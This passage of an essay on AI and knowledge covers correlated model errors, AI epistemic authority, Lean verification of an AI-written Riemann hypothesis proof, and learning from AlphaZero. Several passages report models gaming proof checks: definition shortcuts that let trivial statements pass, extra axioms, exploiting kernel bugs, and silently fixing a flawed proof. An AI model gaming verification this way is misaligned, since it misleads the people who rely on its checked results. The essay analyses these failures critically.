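For three or more systems, knowing how many errors each pair shares isn't enough to work out how often all of them fail together. Suppose three systems each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and every pair shares 40 of those errors. All three fail together on 40 questions if the shared errors are the same for every pair, but on none if the pairs' shared errors don't overlap. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. An estimate from the pairwise overlaps gave only 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

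When several models make the same error, they can outvote the ones that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Users can't rely on the models' confidence to expose shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small sample of hard science questions, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were confident in the wrong answers they shared.

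### Can a machine be an authority?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. On a common view, an authority tells people its own beliefs and intends them to adopt those beliefs, which seems to exclude machines that have no beliefs or intentions. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald replies that an authority can improve other people's beliefs without intentionally passing on its own.

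Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine set a higher standard in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so even a very accurate system is not an expert. But a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. This account fits a radiologist who knows when a model tends to fail, but it offers little guidance to a patient at home, who has no expertise to contribute.

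Eamon Duede, in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), thinks deep learning fits neither of the usual models of trust. Scientists can trust a thermometer because they know how heat moves the liquid inside, and they can trust a colleague because of the colleague's training and ability to give reasons. A large network has no comparable theory behind it and no professional background. Duede concludes that belief in its reliability needs a different kind of justification, which may rest mostly on testing.

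Inkeri Koskinen argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) that testing isn't enough. The paper starts from a widely held view that scientists who can't check one another's work need to trust each other, not just rely on each other, and that only someone who can be held accountable can properly be trusted. Hardwig described scientists' horror at discovering that a colleague has committed fraud, but nobody can blame a model that fabricates data. One could hold the scientists who used the model accountable instead, but they can more easily answer for how carefully they tested it than for a single output that no one could have traced.

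Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that justification belongs to the whole community. Commuters can trust a bridge because engineers understand the standards it has to meet, and the engineers in turn rely on equations that other people proved. This works only if people reason carefully in their own fields and keep assessing their sources in other fields. Hila holds that language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but can't justify it themselves. If specialists accept such information without examining the reasons for it, the chain of trust may no longer lead to anyone who knows those reasons.

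Hila's description of models as transmitters is now too narrow, because AI systems found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis before any person had worked it out. But the worry about specialists doesn't depend on that description, and applies to new results as much as to old ones.

### Fluency and judgement

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* makes a broader objection, listing seven differences between human judgement and a language model's output. People perceive the world, interpret situations, remember experiences, have goals, reason about causes, notice their own uncertainty and care about the consequences. On this account, a model only continues text and cannot test or withdraw a claim. Its users may feel they know something when no one has judged whether it is true, which the paper calls "Epistemia". It holds that search and other tools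 make a system more convincing without making it any more capable of knowledge.

This account fits current systems poorly. Suppose a system writes a program and a claim that the program can handle an empty list. It then runs the program on an empty list, gets an error message, and corrects both. The error message came from running the program, not from a guess about likely text. This evidence is external to the model, just as a thermometer reading is external to the scientist who uses it.

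The claim that nothing inside a model separates truth from falsehood is also too strong. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which read a model's internal activations, and these distinguished true claims from false ones better than the same models' written answers did. The share of false claims that two models both accepted was 13.3 percent when measured by written answers and 9.1 percent when measured by probes. This doesn't show that models hold beliefs, because probes can pick up patterns that merely accompany truth in a particular set of questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a crude and fallible way of withholding judgement. Lindsey and colleagues found that it declines by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. The model may therefore invent an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the facts.

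The objection is more convincing as a claim about readers. *Epistemological Fault Lines* cites experiments in which people treated fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, including a mock trial where jurors found confident witnesses more credible. An answer can look just as polished whether the system ran ten checks or none. The checks can also repeat the original mistake. If a system writes a program based on a wrong assumption about its purpose, it may base its tests on the same assumption, and the wrong program will pass. Users can judge an answer better if they can see which pages the system opened and which tests it ran.

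### When a layperson can tell

Users can reasonably defer to a system when it has a good record on similar questions, or when they can check the part of the answer that matters. A traveller who follows a system's route soon finds out whether it was right. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can open the official leaflet that the system cites. A hospital patient can't test a diagnostic model, but can reasonably rely on it if the hospital has tested it on similar patients and a doctor takes responsibility for the decision.

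Advice is much harder to judge when it answers a one-off question with no clear outcome, such as whether to accept an offer to settle a lawsuit. Two systems may give opposite advice, each with a fluent argument. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts conflict. A third system may only repeat an error made by one of the first two.

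Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that requires no expertise. A user can ask about a claim and its opposite separately, for example whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A system that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. But a system that says 61 is larger and not smaller is consistent, so someone who couldn't compare the numbers wouldn't notice the error. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs. They contradict themselves in six of the ten, and the check misses the other four errors. A user who finds a contradiction therefore has good reason to stop relying on a system, but shouldn't start relying on one just because its answers are consistent.

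If no such check settles the matter, Hardwig's advice for when experts disagree still applies, which is to suspend belief or, if that is impossible, to admit that the choice doesn't rest on good reasons. The person with the settlement offer can also pay a lawyer, who may consult the same systems but is accountable for the advice.

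## Is a theorem known if only a machine has followed its proof?

Unlike the person with the settlement offer, a mathematician who doubts a theorem can read its proof. Anyone who can follow the proof has the same grounds for belief as its author and doesn't have to take the author's word. But since 1976, mathematicians have accepted some theorems whose proofs no person has followed from beginning to end.

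### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered one with as few regions as possible. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. Each arrangement was also "reducible", which means that one could shrink any map containing it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original with four. So the supposed map can't exist. A computer took more than a thousand hours to check that the arrangements were reducible, and nobody could have repeated that work by hand.

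The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept that mathematics is partly empirical. Mathematicians can *survey* a traditional proof, meaning that they can go through all of it and see that it works, but they can't do this with Appel and Haken's. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept a result simply because a genius among them vouches for it. Trusting the computer looks much the same, except that people have evidence, from experience with machines, that computers are reliable.

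Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, A Priori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that a person can know a theorem a priori from a computer's output. A belief is a priori if its justification doesn't depend on sense experience. Someone who works through a long proof on paper needs eyes to read it and memory to keep track of earlier steps, but Burge argued that perception can give people access to a justification without being part of it. He extended people's entitlement to trust one another to cover computers as well, because a computer's results derive from rational sources.

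Burge's entitlement holds only while there is no particular reason for doubt. A student who reads in a textbook that four colours are enough for any map may have no such reason. Tymoczko's account fits the mathematicians of 1976 better than it fits the student, because they had reason to doubt that a new program was free of mistakes and could resolve that doubt only with evidence about the program.

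In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof of the four color theorem that a general-purpose proof checker could verify down to the rules of logic. People still couldn't survey the proof, but they no longer had to trust programs written for this one problem.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, this function is the sum

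ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the usual estimate is about 38,000 too high. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at that size is less than about 1.1 million.

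On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The work took months of repeated attempts under Alpöge's guidance, according to a Quanta report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

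There was no readable paper. Alpöge's note said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too long and too poor to post. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a "joke", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had made the text as long as possible because he found big numbers funny, and he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. The actual length was about 60,000 pages, which would take more than 16 years to read at ten pages a day.

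Computers checked the proof much more quickly. On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began publishing the results of checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the code. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, running 80 threads of computation at once.

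### How a proof checker works

A formal proof in Lean is an object built out of smaller proofs. Suppose *f* is a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even, and *h* is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. Applying *f* to 12 and *h* gives a proof that 12 is even. Before accepting this proof, Lean's checker compares what *f* requires with what *h* proves. If *h* proved only that 12 is divisible by 3, the checker would reject the combination. A long proof contains an enormous number of these comparisons, and none of them requires an understanding of the subject.

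The part of Lean that makes these comparisons is called the kernel. It checks every proof the same way, whether the proof came from a person, a search program or an AI model. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof from Claude without trusting Claude's reasoning, as long as they trust the kernel (a far smaller program), the machine it runs on and the few axioms the proof assumes.

For a long time this was more an ideal than a practice. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that for almost all theorems no formal deduction had ever taken place "or ever will" (quoted in Bernstein (2025), *Papers with computer-checked proofs*). The American mathematician Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, in 1998. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof.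 Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years by his account in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic's models wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the British mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret the claim that a computer has checked a proof. His Xena post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), lists four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly code written by an AI model. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis within about a day and published their answers in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

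Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> is not equal to *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed.

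Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover that mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 and less than 1, the theorem would be true because there are no such whole numbers, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a definition that Lean accepted even though it turned out to cover only the zero function.

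This danger was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code proves a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. In words, the statement is short enough for a student to check: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The exception for 1 is harmless because the zeta function has no value there, and Mathlib assigns one only because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A careful reader would also check how Mathlib defines ζ. Mathlib includes a proof that its function equals the sum above wherever the real part of *s* exceeds 1, which is strong evidence that it is the right function.

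Other statements are much harder to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. When Buzzard wrote, nobody he had met claimed to have checked them all. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was the proof itself. This is reasonable, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false and so unprovable. It is also odd, because people normally check what a theorem means before they ask whether it is true.

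Sometimes the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three papers, none of which had code, over a sign error. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counted around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the conjecture's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw a paper next to a folder of checked code could easily have assumed it did.

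Next, Buzzard asks whether the code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. This is a practical problem with very large proofs. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming agent based on the model that had helped write the proof, so it matters that others repeated the checks and that he published the files for anyone to test.

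The third question is whether the code proves the statement it appears to prove. A programmer, or a model rewarded for success, can change a definition elsewhere in the code so that a familiar name stands for something trivial. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that in one AI research project in 2026, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. To rule this out for Alpöge's code, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that file with the theorem in the code and found the same statement in both.

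Proofs can also rely on extra axioms. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a very short "proof" that Lean marked as checked. A command that lists a proof's axioms exposes the trick, because one of them makes Lean accept the results of its compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Sutherland ran the same command on the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

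Finally, Buzzard asks whether the proof exploits a mistake in the kernel. He had good reason to ask, because a proof published that summer had exploited one.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with the help of AI, which both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted.

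It was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains why. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some components before checking them, so a meaningless expression could get through. Nanoda did check those components, but the week-old version in use had an unrelated mistake and accepted the expression in Kumar's proof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. In standard logic, any claim follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could have been made to accept any claim. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

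De Moura concluded that independent checkers still work, since the false proof had needed two separate bugs. This argument is sound for accidental errors, but the agreement of two checkers, like that of two language models, is weaker evidence when their failures are connected. A third program, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. An AI model that searches for any proof the checkers will accept can also connect otherwise independent failures, by finding an expression that both checkers wrongly accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

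Lawrence Paulson, a British computer scientist who has built proof assistants since the 1980s, was less forgiving. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he blamed designers who put complicated features into the kernel when they could have built them out of simpler rules. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compared such checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. Within days, an AI system specialised in security found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one, which is evidence against his view of independent checkers. His point about complexity still holds, since a smaller kernel leaves less room for mistakes.

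Lean's developers responded by using proof checkers to check other proof checkers. In October they began to distribute con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own soundness (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). According to this proof, con-leche accepts only mathematics that set theory can model, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

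This checking is partly circular. The kernel is used to verify con-leche, which is then used to check the kernel, and Claude wrote both con-leche and most of the proof that con-leche had to check. The soundness proof also covers only con-leche's rules, not the compiler that translates them into machine instructions. The developers therefore produced a second version, con-ron, in another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to contain the same bugs.

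Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. An older version had given no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. Con-ron, the official kernel, lean4lean and several checkers by other programmers also accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with them. Referees have never examined a traditional proof this thoroughly, since a flawed proof would have had to get past all of these programs, two of which have been proved never to accept one.

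### When the formal proof and the written one part ways

Alpöge at least gave readers only one thing to check. OpenAI released many of its results as both a written paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the code may not confirm the paper.

Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. The researchers asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that the code compiled would have thought the original argument was fine.

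The same thing can happen in research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, because it reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the code shows the theorem to be true but leaves the paper's own argument unconfirmed. They don't claim that the paper contains an error, and either calculation may be correct.

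They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. This is a worst-case result. Mathematicians resolve ambiguities in each other's papers every day, and a person can compare a particular lemma with its translation, as Bastounis and his colleagues did. But the comparison takes an expert's time, which formal checking was meant to save. The Riemann hypothesis will also require experts' time once someone writes a readable account of the proof, because the checkers have verified only the 17 million lines and mathematicians will have to referee the account themselves.

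### What kind of knowledge this is

Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis. For a reliabilist, the agreement of so many well-tested checkers easily justifies believing it. The dispute is over what kind of knowledge people now have of the theorem, and whether it is the kind mathematicians want.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He holds that a mathematician knows a result is true only after studying it and becoming personally convinced. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. Lean can fill the sceptic's role, but someone who reads only the verdict has not taken part in the dialogue or sharpened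 any ideas through it.

Friedman's standard is very strict. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took about 100 authors more than 10,000 pages, and mathematicians who use the theorem have rarely read more than a small part of the proof. If this means they don't know the theorem is true, then they don't know much of what they publish either. Trust in a checker also differs from trust in a person. Hardwig's chain of appeals has to end with a person, but the chain for the Riemann proof ends with a file that anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and test, using their own checker or somebody else's. They still depend on programs and hardware, as Tymoczko would point out, but they don't have to take Alpöge's word for it.

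The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) object on other grounds. In *After Math*, they distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp, share and build on. Until recently the two went together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas behind it. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. They accept that OpenAI's formal proof for Navier–Stokes secures certainty, but call the result an answer and not yet a solution, which would have to be both correct and intelligible.

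After Alpöge's release, De Toffoli and Duede extended the argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof is special because it gives people "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem, since in principle a person can check it alone. This argument depends heavily on "in principle", because in principle a person could also read 60,000 pages in 16 years. Humphreys rejected this kind of appeal when others made it about computer simulations, and if it can't make a simulation transparent, it can't distinguish a real proof from a merely logical one either. Their case is stronger on intelligibility, which comes in degrees.

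People can also use the result without understanding its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to give the right answer only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's code proves that it does, so Miller's test became a proven method on the day of the release, before anyone had understood the argument. Many other theorems begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" and no longer need that assumption.

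This is close to Hales's view. He cares most that mathematics is consistent, and reliable enough for science and civilisation to depend on it. That is understandable, since referees spent years unable to settle whether his own proof was right. The opposite failure, a proof that people can read but so far can't rely on, also occurred on 20 November. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that within hours readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it.

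In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston observed that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem came from mathematicians' wish to understand the theorem, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding," he wrote elsewhere, in a line quoted by Bessis (2026) in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Bessis, also a mathematician, gives an example from his own work. One of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, and others developed those definitions into a 700-page book. Nobody yet knows how many ideas of this kind, if any, the Riemann proof contains.

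In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the prominent mathematician Terence Tao (2026) treats the question as one of stages, ranking three AI-assisted results announced that day by how far people have "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, comes first because it has both a readable paper and a formal version. A new Navier–Stokes proof comes second, with a clear strategy but a paper that still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof comes last, and Tao expects people to take some time to digest it, though he notes that they can at least ask a human author.

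Formal proofs have helped people digest mathematics before. The German mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his theorems and asked for a formal check. Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof, though they did not fully understand it when they started, according to Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. But Scholze wrote his proof for people, and much of Alpöge's code probably serves no purpose.

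Some of the difficulty may therefore lie in how the proof is written. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that shorter proofs are easier to understand among readers who share the same concepts. A model that never introduces a useful definition has to repeat the same pattern of steps each time, so a better-organised version of its proof may exist. According to Hales, programmers cut an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The shorter version is still far too long to read, so shortening alone won't be enough to let people follow such a proof.

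Outsiders began mapping the Riemann proof within hours of its release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. The argument first shows that certain sums over primes stay below a limit throughout very long ranges. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line with real part ½, those sums would exceed the limit somewhere, so there is no such zero. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left. A number theorist can follow the second and third steps today. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which draws on several of the most demanding areas of modern number theory. For that step, readers have little more than the code.

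## Can people learn from systems they cannot follow?

Mathematicians studying the Riemann proof can at least read any step they choose, while scientists studying a trained network have its predictions and a very large file of numbers. Philosophers disagree about whether these are enough to understand what the network predicts. Several research teams have tried to extract what a system has learned and teach it to people.

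### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is not the main obstacle to learning from a model. Sullivan starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, which can be run with two types of coin on a checkerboard. It has one rule: a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other type. Eventually, the two types end up in separate areas.

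Schelling's model shows how a city could become segregated even if everyone would be content with 30 percent of their neighbours being like them, but not why any actual city is segregated. To learn that, researchers needed evidence about why people move house. They gathered it only years later, and it gave the model limited support. Tracking every coin in the model would not have supplied this evidence. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world *link uncertainty*.

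Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first distinguishes cancerous moles from harmless ones in photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they can use the network to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions rather than the causes of disease. The third predicts from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women given five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also relied on grooming and poses. Sullivan concludes that people can learn most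 from the first network and least from the third.

This comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are opaque. An example in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) suggests that opacity does matter. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. The most accurate model was a neural network. But a second model, trained on the same data and written as readable rules, predicted a very low risk of death for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they didn't put it into use.

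Sullivan rightly treats this as a failure of the link between the model and the world. But the researchers found the failure by reading a transparent model, and might have missed it with only the network. People often need to know which features a model relies on to judge how well it is linked to the world, so the problem of the link is hard to separate from the problem of opacity. Sullivan partly accepts this by asking for more transparency where inductive risk is greater.

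The answer also depends on what counts as understanding. Critics of Sullivan's view grant that a network can point researchers towards good hypotheses, or show that a disease can be predicted from medical records. They deny that this explains why people fall ill, because an accurate prediction may depend on something that merely accompanies the cause.

### Shapes without a theory of folding

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a useful test of this dispute because strong evidence connects its predictions to real proteins, but its users still lack an explanation for them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. By 2020 biologists had worked out about 170,000 of these shapes, mostly through slow and expensive experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, with near-atomic precision. Scientists still have no general principle that explains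 how a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape.

AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes help people understand some things, such as why one drug molecule fits into a protein and another doesn't. But nobody can use AlphaFold to explain why a protein folds as it does, and checking more of its predictions against experiments wouldn't change that. The obstacle here is that the network is opaque. It may have learned a principle of folding that nobody can extract from it.

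*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* takes up a prior question, whether the predictions are scientific knowledge at all. Most scientists who use them never test them. The paper sets out three claims that are plausible separately but can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
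- Nothing is scientific knowledge if no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

The paper rejects the third claim. It follows the philosopher Alexander Bird, who treats scientific knowledge as belonging to science as a whole rather than to individual scientists. On this view, a principle of protein folding encoded in AlphaFold could be part of scientific knowledge even though no scientist knows it.

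The second claim seems easier to reject. The paper defends it by comparing AlphaFold's success rate to the odds in a lottery: people who know that one ticket in a million wins still don't know that their own will lose. But the odds are the same for every ticket, while AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein. A biologist may therefore know a protein's shape much as the sailor with the tide table knows the time of high water, without understanding what produces it.

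### Extracting an idea from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), researchers looked for ideas that the program used and people didn't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

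The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably require something the program learned late in its training. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for each position they recorded the continuation it chose and others it rejected.

At every step of a continuation, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers. One of the layers they studied has 16,384. The researchers searched for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the chosen continuation a higher score than the rejected one at every step:

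*v* · *z*<sub>chosen</sub> > *v* · *z*<sub>rejected</sub>

Here *z* is the layer's list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (3, 1, 5) in the chosen continuation and (1, 1, 6) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would give scores of 3 and 1, so they would pass. The method favours small weights, which makes most of them zero. Each list of weights it finds is a candidate concept.

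Many candidates describe only a single position or something players already know. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn from them. They used a version that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then checked for novelty by trying to reconstruct each concept from the network's internal states during grandmasters' games and during AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 percent of those left. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survive.

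The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
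| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25 percent of the puzzles to 47 percent. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn weakened the opponent's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose without that pawn move.

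The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is weaker than the totals suggest. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have learned mainly to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves.

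The grandmasters learned from examples rather than explanations. Nobody gave them names for the concepts, and the researchers themselves found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. This is the sort of knowledge Polanyi described, here passed from a machine to a person. There may be a limit to how much people can learn this way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess network of grandmaster strength. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength.

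### Seventy years of Go

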